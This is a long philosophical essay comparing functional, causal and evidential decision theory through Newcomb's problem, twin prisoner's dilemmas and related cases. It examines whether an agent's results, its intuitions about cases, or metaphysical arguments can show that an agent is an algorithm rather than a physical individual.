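FDT comes first or ties for first in every row. CDT and EDT each do worse than the other in at least one row, so before FDT a two-boxer could argue that, since neither theory always makes people richer, we need another standard, such as avoiding dominated acts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we no longer need another standard if one theory does best in every case.

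Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments based on the transparent boxes. Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000, and if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. An evidential agent would also pay for a blindfold. With it on, she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without it, she sees into box B, takes both boxes and expects $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. A functional agent never pays to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments depend on the results, because binding or blindfolding oneself would be pointless if it didn't bring more utility.

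They also ask what a parent would want for a beloved daughter. Whichever theory the parent accepts, it would be good news that the daughter follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. It would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

Two-boxers usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. We can invent a problem that rewards any theory, however silly. Suppose a predictor gives a fortune to everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and punishes everyone else. Nobody would conclude that we should choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this problem is unfair, because the predictor rewards people for how they decide. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the predictor expects the agent to do. An agent can get the million with any theory, as long as they predictably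 take one box.

### Different agents, different problems

Kollin objected in 2022 that the comparison in the twins' case does not tell us which decision theory is better. The argument runs as follows:

1. A decision problem includes at least one agent, so part of stating the problem is saying what the agent is.
2. FDT comes with the algorithmic ontology, while CDT and EDT usually come with the physical one. So for a functional agent the person in the other room is also her, while for a causal agent he is someone else.
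3. The theories are therefore answering different problems. To compare their results, we would need a version of the problem that is neutral between the ontologies, and we don't have one.
4. So the larger sum that functional agents receive from their twins is not evidence that FDT is the better decision theory.

Kollin compares this to two hedonistic utilitarians, who both judge acts by the pleasure and pain they produce but disagree about which beings are conscious. If only one of them thinks lobsters can suffer, they will give a cook different advice. We would learn nothing about ethics by comparing their advice, because they hold the same ethical theory.

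Kollin recommends choosing an ontology first, on grounds other than better results, and then comparing decision theories within it. Within the same ontology, FDT and ordinary CDT differ only in whether the agent is updateless. That makes no difference in the twin case, so the whole $999,000 gap between the two theories there comes from the ontology.

The third step seems too strong, because we can describe the results without either ontology. Two people in separate rooms each press a button, and someone hands each of them some money. Pairs of functional agents leave with $1,000,000 each and pairs of causal agents with $1,000 each. Lewis and Anna can both verify these amounts.

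Anna and Lewis disagree about how much of the difference is due to one prisoner's choice. When we compare a functional pair with a causal pair, we change both prisoners at once. If we change only one prisoner's theory, that prisoner does $1,000 better as a causal agent than as a functional one. Anna thinks we should compare pairs, because the two prisoners are one agent and cannot change separately, while Lewis thinks we should change one prisoner at a time. Both measure results in money, but they must agree about what varies with a choice, or about whether evidence counts, before they can agree on which amounts to compare.

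### Genetic decision theory

A defender of FDT could accept that the twins' case compares ontologies and say that it was meant to. On this view, one thing we want from an ontology is that people who use it do well. Kollin answers with a reductio, arguing that this view must be wrong because it leads to an absurd conclusion.

Kollin combines a causal rule with an ontology on which an agent is her genetic material, so that everyone with the same genes is the same agent. Kollin calls the result genetic decision theory. If identical twins follow it in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, each thinks that she and her sister are one agent and will make one choice, so both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000. They do better than causal agents by exactly as much as functional agents do, but nobody has given any reason to think that people are their genes. If good results supported the algorithmic ontology,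 they would support this one too.

One commenter replied that we can check the genetic ontology and see that it is false. Anyone who has grown up with an identical twin knows that twins often decide differently, so it is a mistake to treat them as a single agent. The commenter thought that an agent who follows CDT makes the opposite mistake in Newcomb's problem by assuming that she has no copies, when there may be one in the predictor's head.

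Kollin agreed, for this reason, that the genetic ontology is bad. But someone who rejects it because it predicts people's behaviour wrongly is judging it by its accuracy, not by how much money it brings. A CDT agent could know that the predictor has a copy of her and disregard the copy because she can't affect it, so she need not be deluded about anything.

Another commenter pointed out that someone could exploit a genetic agent. If her sister has the same genes but follows CDT, the agent cooperates and gets nothing, while the sister defects and gets $1,001,000. The commenter asked whether timeless decision theory, the version of FDT that is not updateless, has a similar weakness. It seems not to have this one, because two prisoners who run the same computation on the same input will produce the same output unless a machine fails. An agent with a strict algorithmic ontology can lose this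 way only if she is mistaken about which program the other prisoner runs.

This is an advantage over the genetic ontology. But the genetic agent loses her money because her inaccurate ontology led her to predict her sister's choice wrongly. In a town where parents brought up all identical twins to believe in genetic decision theory, every pair would cooperate and collect the full amount, and every twin would correctly predict what the other would do. The theory would still be false, because if someone talked one twin out of it, she would start to defect while her sister, who has the same genes, went on cooperating.

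The same test applies to Anna. If someone alters the program in one room, the program in the other room doesn't change. Anna will reply that the altered prisoner is no longer an instance of her. That is consistent, but it means her ontology passes the test because of how she defines an instance, not because a risky prediction came true.

When nobody tampers with the programs, Anna and Lewis make the same predictions. Lewis can be certain that his twin will choose as he does. Kollin suggests that the algorithmic ontology may be more accurate because an agent who adopts it knows that she and her twin will make the same choice, but someone with the physical ontology can know this too. Anna and Lewis disagree only about what the twin would have done if the agent had chosen differently, and no record of what people actually did can settle that. Accuracy therefore rules out the genetic ontology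 but does not decide between the physical and algorithmic ones. Anyone who wants to choose between those two by their results has to rely on the winnings, which the twins in the imaginary town also had.

### Where functional agents do worse

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that functional agents get better results. An agent who already sees $1,000,000 in the transparent box will leave with $1,001,000 if she follows CDT and $1,000,000 if she follows FDT. Someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never face blackmail again, does far better by paying. Functional agents do better only if we count how often each kind of agent gets into these situations. Schwarz thinks it is reasonable to count this, but gives a case where doing so doesn't help functional agents.

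A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that having one would make his life miserable, although he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose that the man values a childless life at 100, a miserable one at 80 and never existing at 0. Suppose also that if FDT advised against having children, there is a probability of 0.5 that he would not exist. A functional agent compares:

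- His decision function yields "no child": 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50
- His decision function yields "child": 80

In the case Schwarz calls Procreation, the agent has the child and is miserable. A causal agent with the same kind of father notices that he already exists, so he chooses not to have a child and gets 100.

The functional agent reaches this verdict only because he has two commitments. Because he has the algorithmic ontology, he thinks his father's choice varies with his own. Because he is updateless, he gives weight to the possibility that he doesn't exist, although he knows he does. If he gave up either, he would remain childless. An updateless causal agent with the physical ontology would not think his policy affects his father, and a functional agent who took his own existence as given would have no reason to protect it.

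A reader replied to Schwarz that the case is impossible if each son is certain to choose as his father did. The father must have had a child because his own father faced the same choice, and so on back to an ancestor who did not owe his existence to such a choice. That ancestor would have had no reason to have a child, so the family would have ended with him. Schwarz answered that he had not assumed certainty in any of his cases. He accepted that selfish functional agents often do better than selfish causal agents on average across a population. But he preferred to test a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, and causal agents generally do better on that test. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

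Yudkowsky and Soares can try to exclude some problems as unfair. Schwarz quotes them as saying that a dilemma is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in that dilemma. He asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. FDT does best only on a notion of dependence designed for FDT.

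That notion would also make it hard to exclude Procreation. The father's choice depends on the man's decision function in the same way as a twin's choice depends on the agent's. If a functional agent counts her twin's cooperation as a result of her own decision, the man should count his birth as a result of his. He can then say that he did well, because he got 80 when his other option was worth 50.

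Schwarz also points out that we could get good results in the twins' case by changing what people want. Suppose that each prisoner follows CDT, has the physical ontology, and cares as much about the other's money as about her own. She adds the two payments together:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $2,000 |

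Cooperating is now better whatever the twin does, so both prisoners cooperate and each receives $1,000,000, as functional agents would. If someone wanted to build prisoners who leave with a lot of money, she could give them either FDT or a concern for each other. She could not tell from the amount they take home which of these she had given them, or therefore whether they regard themselves as algorithms.

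### Looking for a neutral measure

Another reply to Kollin was that we could let the theories compete. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other, and he counted the points each program earned. A similar tournament could include Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the prisoner's dilemma, and we could see which theory's followers finish with the most points.

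The result would depend on how often each problem came up. Kollin noted that functional agents would do worse in a world with many Procreation problems and better in one with many counterfactual muggings. A policy of paying in the mugging is worth about $4,950 each time. If each Procreation problem cost a functional agent the equivalent of $49,500, she would need to meet more than ten muggings for every Procreation problem to do better overall. Another commenter observed that only a theory that never does worse than its rivals could win under every mix of problems. Kollin added that if functional agents did better than updateless causal agents, it would be because of how functional agents think of themselves, so we should discuss that directly.

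We would also have to decide how to measure which theory does better. Caspar Oesterheld, quoted in the forum discussion *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer*, argues that there is no agreed way to do this, even in a single problem. He suggests that finding a measure is "decision theory-complete", meaning probably as hard as finding the right decision theory. He also thinks it is fairly easy to match plausible measures with plausible theories.

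The match is easy to see if we apply three measures to problems from earlier sections:

| Which option scores better? | Newcomb | Twins | Full transparent box | XOR Blackmail letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average result for people who saw the same thing and did the same act** | One box | Cooperate | Both boxes | Pay |
| **Result with everything the act doesn't cause held fixed** | Both boxes | Defect | Both boxes | Refuse |
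| **Average result for everyone with the same policy, whatever they saw** | One box | Cooperate | One box | Refuse |

The rows reproduce the verdicts of EDT, CDT and FDT, in that order.

A defender of FDT once claimed that a real experiment with XOR Blackmail would easily show EDT to be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 people, half of whom have termites. If all of them would pay, the 500 without termites get letters and lose $1,000 each, while the other 500 get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each. The average loss is $500,500. If all of them would refuse, the 500 with termites get letters and lose $1,000,000 each, and the average loss is $500,000, so refusers do $500 better on average. But an evidentialist could accept all of this data and look only at the people who received a letter, since they are the ones who have to decide. Among them, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000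 each.

Judging acts by what has worked in the past also favours one side, as Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. Suppose someone faces Newcomb's problem thousands of times, records what she gets, and repeats whichever act has brought the higher average. One-boxing will have brought her far more, so she settles on one box. A causal theorist will say that she has mistaken a correlation for an effect.

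Evidentialists have their own argument from results, known as "Why ain'cha rich?" after an article by Lewis. They argue that it is rational to take one box because one-boxers foreseeably do better than two-boxers. Frank Arntzenius replied with a case in which evidential agents lose money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, an evidential agent prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because she would win $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 instead of $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

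Ahmed answers that evidential agents do not "foreseeably" do worse here, because once the gambler has heard the prediction, the bet on the Red Sox has the higher expected return. Schwarz objects that this assumes we should judge a theory by its expected payoff at the time of the decision, using ordinary conditional probabilities. That is exactly what EDT requires, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept EDT.

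Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, make a similar complaint about rules for forming beliefs as well as for making decisions. They consider several things that people might mean when they say that a rule wins:

- It never leads anyone to choose a course of action that she is certain is worse for her than another. Many incompatible rules meet this condition, so it rules out very little.
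- It does well in the long run, as someone tries different strategies and keeps the best. This is no help when people can't observe the outcomes they care about, or when one bad mistake would leave them no second chance.
- It has done well so far. People's gut feelings have been fairly good guides to whom they can trust, but we would not rely on them to pick shares. To expect past success to continue, we need some reason to think that whatever produced it is still at work.
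- It leads to behaviour that already seems right. In that case we are relying on an intuition about the behaviour, and calling it "winning" adds nothing.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than their results, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. In a separate comment, DiGiovanni says that people who use the algorithmic ontology to justify one-boxing in the transparent case are making the substantive claim that it makes sense to regard oneself as an algorithm over and above one's particular physical instance. If Clifton and DiGiovanni are right, a defender of that claim would have to support it with such a principle, and couldn't rely only on the fact that one-boxers get the million.

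### How much the results can support

The argument from results is strongest when we ask which policy an agent should want before anything happens. Causal, evidential and functional agents mostly give the same answer, as they do about the transparent boxes. A two-boxer who agrees but still takes both boxes has to explain why the rational act is one she would have paid to prevent herself from performing. She can say that it is sometimes best to have an irrational character, but that is an uncomfortable claim for a theory of how to get what one wants.

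A game devised by Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, shows why it matters that we choose the policy in advance. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the player, but not to a demon. The player says "up" or "down". The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. He now guesses how the coin landed, and he tries to be right. If he has learned nothing useful from her answer, or if it surprises him, he guesses at random. The player receives:

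| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, "up"** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, "down"** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, "up"** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, "down"** | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an evidential agent expects the demon to have predicted her answer. If she says "up", he will have to guess at random, which gives her an average of 34. If she says "down", he will work out that the coin landed tails, which gives her 44. So she says "down". Over many games she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average.

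Causal theorists disagree about what to say after tails. Weatherson follows a version of CDT that Gallow proposed, which in this game means adding up each answer's payoffs under the two possible predictions and choosing the answer with the higher total. "Up" would bring 34 if the demon had predicted it and 40 if he hadn't, for a total of 74. "Down" would bring 22 and 44, for a total of 66. An agent who follows Gallow therefore always says "up", and the demon always has to guess. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127, three times what the evidential agent gets.

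Weatherson concludes that evidentialists should stop using the argument from results. He does not conclude that Gallow's theory is better than EDT, since that theory does worse in Newcomb's problem. If we change the prize of 400 to any number between 0 and 60, both agents say what they said before, but the evidential agent gets more. Their choices differ after tails, when neither has any reason to consider that prize, yet its size determines which of them is richer.

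Weatherson says that his argument does not apply to theories like FDT, and we can check this by ranking whole plans before the toss. With the original prizes, always saying "up" averages 127, and switching to "down" after tails averages 42. If the prize of 400 is cut to 50, always saying "up" averages 39.5, and switching still averages 42. An agent who chooses the best plan in advance changes her answer when the prize changes, and gets the higher average both times. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that a theory judged by its results would give this result.

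But she gets this result by being updateless, which doesn't require her to think she is an algorithm. As with the transparent boxes, an updateless causal agent with the physical ontology does equally well, and she earns less only against a twin. An updateless evidentialist with the physical ontology also cooperates with the twin. She earns as much as the functional agent in every row of the results table except perhaps the Smoking Lesion, where only $1,000 is at stake and evidentialists disagree about what their theory recommends.

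The cousin runs a different program from the agent but usually makes the same choice. The evidentialist cooperates with the cousin and gets more on average than a functional agent with a strict algorithmic ontology, who defects. The functional agent would say that cooperating would not have changed what the cousin did, which is also what Lewis says about his twin.

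## Whether verdicts are evidence, and what else could settle the ontology

A defender of FDT can drop the appeal to winnings and say that one ought to cooperate with an exact twin. Perhaps nobody can yet tell whether this conviction concerns what an agent is or how an agent should choose. We could still take cooperation as given, so that recommending defection counts against any combination of ontology and rule. Kollin considered this reply in 2022, when arguing against comparing theories that come with different ontologies, and had some sympathy with it. If we take cooperation as given, the fact that FDT recommends it and CDT recommends defecting gives us some information about which ontology is reasonable.

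### What a fixed verdict would tell us

How much information it carries depends on what we already think of the evidential rule. Let a be the probability that the algorithmic ontology is correct and e the probability that the evidential rule is correct, and suppose that the two questions are independent. Cooperation rules out only the physical ontology combined with the causal rule, which had a probability of (1 − a) × (1 − e). So:

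P(algorithmic, given that cooperation is right) = a ÷ (1 − (1 − a) × (1 − e))

If a is 0.5 to begin with, the results are:

| Probability of the evidential rule | Probability of the algorithmic ontology, once cooperation is given |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.91 |
| **0.5** | 0.67 |
| **0.9** | 0.53 |

Someone who is nearly sure that EDT is wrong will therefore see the twins' case as strong support for the algorithmic ontology, while Ben will learn almost nothing about the ontology from it. Most of that support depends on the first person's objection to EDT, and she would lose it if she gave up that objection.

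Kollin doubts that many intuitions are as hard to divide as the reply assumes, and uses his own as an example. He finds it somewhat plausible that a reasonable ontology should tell him that he determines what an exactly identical agent does, rather than merely having evidence about it. But he also wants to cooperate with an agent who is only similar to him. He thinks ontology has little to do with this, because he would need the evidential rule to cooperate there. Comparing the two cases therefore lets him assign one part of his intuition to ontology and another to the rule.

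This won't work for everyone. Someone who feels equally sure about the twin and the cousin, but has no idea why, can rule out a strict algorithmic ontology combined with the causal rule, but not much else.

Kollin also asks why we should compare theories at all once we know what we want from an ontology. If we want agents to think they determine the choices of identical agents, we can check each ontology for this directly. And the reply does not defend what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, because they recommend mutual cooperation for the money it brings rather than treating it as a starting point.

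### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni's 2026 essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* raises the more basic objection that a verdict is the wrong kind of thing to take as given. He imagines a clever friend who has been playing a dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for her to work out the odds, but it seemed obvious to her that she should play. She explains that this is why it makes sense to give a higher probability to the outcomes in which she wins.

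She could have started from the game instead. Suppose it costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a six-sided die comes up even. She has no reason to favour any face, so she gives each a probability of one sixth. Her average profit is then 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, which gives her a reason to play without assuming that she should.

DiGiovanni's argument that a verdict-level intuition can't justify a decision theory runs roughly as follows:

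1. A reason for an act is a consideration about the situation that makes the act worth choosing.
2. The verdict "I should do A" is only a claim that one has decisive reasons to do A.
3. If the verdict justifies anything, then, the justification has to come from those reasons.
4. So once we have counted the reasons, the verdict adds nothing to them.

DiGiovanni thinks verdicts are still useful for finding reasons. Suppose a stranger asks for the $5,000 that someone was about to give to a malaria charity. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on seven, turn the whole accessible universe into a utopia. He can prove he is telling the truth. Most people feel sure they should refuse. A philosopher might accommodate them by capping the utility function, so that no utopia is valuable enough to make the bet worthwhile. DiGiovanni objects that a utility function is supposed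 to represent how much someone values things, so the philosopher should ask herself whether a utopia really is a trillion times better than a saved life. If she decides it is, her wish to refuse doesn't justify giving the utopia a lower utility.

He treats the twins in the same way. He feels sure that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself, and also that he should smoke in the Smoking Lesion. When he looks for a reason to smoke, he finds the thought that choosing isn't about "managing the news", or picking acts because they would be evidence of good outcomes. When he looks for a reason to cooperate, he finds that the other man is logically guaranteed to cooperate if and only if he does. But that sounds like managing the news too. He then has two candidates to examine:

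- The expected values that matter are evidential, so news management is acceptable after all.
- He can in some sense cause outcomes without physically causing them.

According to FDT, DiGiovanni is every copy of his decision algorithm. He answers that he seems to be just a human. He allows that there may be good arguments that he is an algorithm, but he does not count his wish to cooperate among them, because he thinks his view of what a decision-maker is should inform his verdicts and not the reverse. The bakery manager would get this order wrong if she inferred from her wish to cut the price of bread that she must be setting it for only one shop.

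### Whether verdicts could still be evidence

The argument is more convincing about reasons for acting than about evidence for a theory. A doctor's opinion that a patient needs an operation may be good evidence that something is wrong with the patient, even though the opinion is not itself part of what is wrong. A colleague would be foolish to ignore it because she had not yet found the cause. Similarly, a strong sense that one should cooperate might be evidence of a reason that nobody has yet stated.

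DiGiovanni accepts that an intuition can work as a prediction of this kind, but he doubts that verdict-level intuitions are good predictions once someone has thought hard about a case. The doctor learns from earlier patients whether her opinions were right, but nobody gets such feedback on Newcomb's problem. He says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's guesses about missing reasons are usually correct, but he hasn't seen anyone point to such a record.

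The surveys give him some support, since professional philosophers divide nearly evenly over Newcomb's problem, and many of them must be wrong if it has one right answer. Isaacs and Levinstein cite that controversy in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* when they deny that one-boxing alone shows that EDT mismanages the news. They add that FDT also recommends one-boxing but doesn't manage the news as EDT does. But disagreement over Newcomb's problem doesn't show that people's intuitions about exact twins are equally unreliable.

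DiGiovanni does not apply the same test to intuitions about reasons. Someone who finds it arbitrary to give two symmetrical outcomes different probabilities is expressing what she finds acceptable, he says, not making a prediction, so we can't ask how often she is right. A critic may ask why someone who says "I must cooperate with my copy" isn't also just expressing what she finds acceptable. DiGiovanni answers that she is claiming that some further reason exists, while someone who says "prefer what would certainly cause better consequences" is not.

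That difference is real, but it is easy to get around in the twins' case. DiGiovanni allows that a reason can be specific to one case, and his example is the guaranteed match between the two choices. A cooperator can therefore say that the match itself counts in favour of cooperating and that she needs no deeper reason. This is more than a bare verdict, because she has named a feature of the situation. But Anna and Ben can both agree with her, and they would give different explanations of why the match matters, so a reason of the kind DiGiovanni permits can be as uninformative about ontology as the verdict was.

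### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers think that verdicts and principles can support each other. In 1955, Nelson Goodman described how this works for the rules of logic. We amend a rule if it allows an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal "reflective equilibrium". Considered judgments are those a person makes in good conditions for judging, and she reaches reflective equilibrium when she has revised these judgments and her principles, where necessary, so that they fit together.

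Suppose she starts with the principle that one should not manage the news, and the judgments that one should smoke and that one should cooperate with a twin. If she can't hold all three, she could qualify the principle, give up one of the judgments, or change her account of what an agent is so that cooperating no longer counts as managing the news. Under this method, she should choose the combination she finds most credible as a whole, without giving the principle priority merely because it is more general.

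DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways to understand going back and forth between cases and principles. If it is only a way to discover reasons, he has no objection, though he would prefer not to use the name. On the more common understanding, the judgment about the twins directly justifies the principles that fit it. He thinks his argument applies unchanged to this understanding, even for people who believe that all justification depends on how well beliefs cohere. They can say that reasons support one another, but a verdict is still only a report that there are reasons.

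Someone who accepts reflective equilibrium can share part of his complaint. In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels defended a wide version of the method, which also includes background theories, such as a theory of what a person is. He required these theories to draw support from judgments that are, to a significant degree, different from those the principles have to fit. Otherwise the theories would only restate the judgments we started with. Anna may therefore include her ontology among her background theories, but it adds support for cooperating only if she has a reason to accept it other than her wish to cooperate.

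Other philosophers treat some verdicts as basic. DiGiovanni counts Michael Huemer among them because of Huemer's objections to utilitarianism. DiGiovanni also quotes Andreas Mogensen, who argued in 2021 that an impartial donor cannot tell whether giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants the wishes of sick children, because the long-run effects of the two gifts are too hard to compare. Mogensen was still inclined to think that the malaria charity is better and that one of his premises must be false, although he could not say which.

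DiGiovanni's opponents can compare verdicts with perception. Someone who seems to see a table is entitled to believe it is there, unless she has grounds for doubt, without first proving that her eyes work. DiGiovanni accepts this about tables but points out that seeing a table is not a claim to possess some other reason. Memory is perhaps a better comparison for his opponents. Someone may know that the Bristol train leaves from platform 4 but have forgotten who told her. Her belief depends on a reason she can no longer give, yet she is still right to act on it. But we trust memory for train platforms because we have so often checked it, and the question remains whether anyone has checked our intuitions about twins.

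### Grounds for the algorithmic ontology

Wei Dai has argued for the algorithmic ontology without starting from a verdict. Somebody on LessWrong had asked for arguments that clearly support the ontology, and ruled out the intuition about twins because a physical evidentialist shares it. Dai answered that he had adopted the algorithmic ontology because it seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. A program that knows its own source code S could define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from the statement "S outputs X". Dai could not see how to give a comparable definition on the physical ontology, because even a superintelligent machine could not know every detail of itself as a physical system.

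The questioner replied that an agent doesn't need those details. "Deciding" may be a vague concept that we still want to reason about. A physical evidentialist can ask what she expects to happen if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do X, given everything else she knows, including how she has been reasoning.

Even if Dai's definition is more exact, it's not obvious that exactness tells us what the agent is. A railway company can identify the 9:15 to Leeds by its timetable entry, and nobody could identify it by listing the position of every atom in the carriages, but the train carries the passengers, not the timetable entry. Dai presented the definition as something that might work once several open problems were solved, including how to evaluate the logical counterfactuals on which it relies.

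Soares gives a different kind of support in *notes on can you control the past*, a reply to an essay by Carlsmith. He says that cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires several instances of the agent's decision algorithm, which is much smaller than her whole mind. We imagine an exact duplicate to make the point vivid. In real life, people find only another copy of the part that makes the decision, and Soares thinks that is enough for cooperation.

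This lets him say what "you" can control. As a first approximation, you may have instances at different times and places, and you control what comes after each of them, including things that come before some of your other instances. You can't control anything that comes before the earliest one. If a predictor worked through the agent's decision algorithm yesterday and then filled box B, the agent controls whether the million is in the box. Suzie can't control the state of the world in 10 million BC, because it came before any instance of her algorithm, so it seems she should take Bet 1.

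Soares's account makes the algorithmic ontology more believable for human beings, who never meet exact duplicates of themselves. It also avoids saying that an agent can affect arbitrary parts of the past. But it assumes that "you" refers to the decision-making part wherever it occurs, and Lewis would say it refers to one man in one room. We would also need to know when two people share that part, which is the problem the cousin raised.

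Kollin also mentions that agency may appear only at a high level of description, as a traffic jam does. An account in terms of particular physical things might then be too detailed to capture what we care about, while an algorithm would leave out the right amount of detail. This seems a good argument against identifying an agent with an exact arrangement of atoms, but people who hold the physical ontology rarely do that. They can describe Lewis in terms of his beliefs and plans and still insist that there is only one of him.

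### Grounds against it

The person who questioned Dai thought it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions we use to represent physical processes. A commenter on Kollin's post had made a stronger claim, that algorithms are mathematical objects and so cannot cause anything. Someone else suggested that the physical ontology is a special case of the algorithmic one, since an algorithm can simulate any physical process. But a simulated storm does not get anyone wet, so simulating a process is not the same as being that process.

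The claim that algorithms cause nothing need not be a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because facts about mathematical objects can explain physical events without causing them. A caretaker who tries to set out 23 chairs in several equal rows, with more than one chair in each, will always fail because 23 is prime, even though the number exerts no force on the chairs. Likewise, the fact that a certain function yields "cooperate" may explain why both twins cooperate.

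But a fact can explain an outcome without being under anyone's control. The caretaker, for example, has no say over whether 23 is prime. Lewis could agree that one function explains what both prisoners do and still deny that either of them determines its output. Anna needs the further claim that she determines the output by deliberating. She can defend this by pointing out that her deliberation is the computation, so no output exists apart from reasoning like hers. Lewis will accept that her reasoning produces the output in her own room. That leaves the question of whether it also determines the output in the other room, which neither of them can answer by saying more about algorithms in general.

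A separate difficulty is that people don't know their source code, if they have any. Dai said this made him somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic approach, although he thought the physical ontology didn't help with it either. One commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* gave an example in which an intelligent human plays a prisoner's dilemma against a machine that has cooperated with several functional agents. He correctly concludes that a functional agent would cooperate here, so he cooperates. The machine defects because it has calculated that he would reach that conclusion whether or not it cooperated. He had copied a functional agent's verdict without being an instance of one. With the payoffs used for the twins, he would get nothing and the machine would get $1,001,000. Soares's smaller decision algorithm doesn't clearly protect him, since he would need some way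 to tell whether he and his opponent were running it.

The most serious objection concerns logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that working out how other things depend on a function's output is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem is not well posed, because the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist.

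Some mathematical theories, including ordinary arithmetic, are strong enough to prove the output of any program that halts. Suppose a program outputs "cooperate". Such a theory proves this, and also proves that the program has only one output. Adding the assumption that it outputs "defect" therefore creates a contradiction, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. So the assumption implies both that the twin defects and that he cooperates.

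We can't keep only the sensible conclusions by stopping before the absurd ones, because the answer depends on which steps we take first, and the supposition doesn't tell us where to start. One forum writer illustrates this by supposing that 1 + 1 = 3. Since 2 is 1 + 1, 2 = 3. But 1 is also 1 + 1 − 1, which is now 3 − 1, or 2. So 1 + 1 is 2 + 2, and 2 = 4.

A 2023 draft by Martín Soto, which a commenter quotes under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, shows the same trouble inside an agent. Suppose a predictor wants to know what she would do if a particular digit of pi, which is odd, were even. He can run her algorithm and tell her that the digit is even, but she may calculate it herself and notice that he is lying. To prevent this, he would have to change the part of her computation that works out the digit, and nobody has a principled way to identify that part. Schmied, who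 wrote the post, answered that some part of her must be doing the calculation, so the idea is at least meaningful.

jessicata's target is the formula in the 2017 paper, and not every theory that treats the agent as an algorithm. A program could instead condition on its own output, as Dai prefers. But it would then be using the evidential rule, and the two ontologies give an evidentialist the same answers, apart from a possible exception in the Smoking Lesion. If jessicata is right, the algorithmic ontology survives mainly in theories where it makes no difference to what anyone should do.

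This helps Lewis little if he also believes in determinism. He then has to say what would be true if a man had chosen differently, even though the past and the laws fixed his choice, and we have seen that this is hard. But his theory of such suppositions is better developed than Anna's theory of hers. Kollin suggests that the extra problems of moving from physics to logic could be a practical reason to keep the physical ontology. Those problems are a reason for caution about using the algorithmic ontology now, but only weak evidence that it is false.

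### Schmied's call for explicit metaphysics

Elias Schmied thinks that people who argue about FDT should say openly what they believe about reality. He published three posts on the subject in July and August 2026, collected them as *Decision theory and metaphysics*, and described them as mostly a synthesis of existing ideas. The first reinterprets the puzzling recommendations as commitments. The second, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, starts from a case where nobody has had a chance to commit to anything.

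A nearly perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, and he would not have made it if he had expected the agent to refuse. The agent is an artificial mind that came into existence a moment ago. FDT recommends refusing. It is true that agents who refuse seldom receive such threats, but this one has received it, and Schmied asks how refusing could help now. He finds three answers:

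- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing the agent makes it true that the predictor leaves her alone there.
- Only one reality exists, but refusing makes the one in which she received the threat impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- She may be the abstract computation that the predictor consulted, and so be settling what happens in the physical world.

Each answer goes well beyond what most people believe, but Schmied thinks they would find FDT reasonable if they accepted one. He quotes Soares as agreeing that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to Soares's position, whereas complaining that he passes up a guaranteed payoff would not.

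Only the third answer is about what the agent is. The blackmail case tests whether the agent is updateless, and an updateless causal agent with the physical ontology also refuses to pay. Schmied says he uses "FDT" mainly to mean updatelessness. So his list is good evidence that updatelessness needs defending, but someone could accept his first answer and still defect against her twin.

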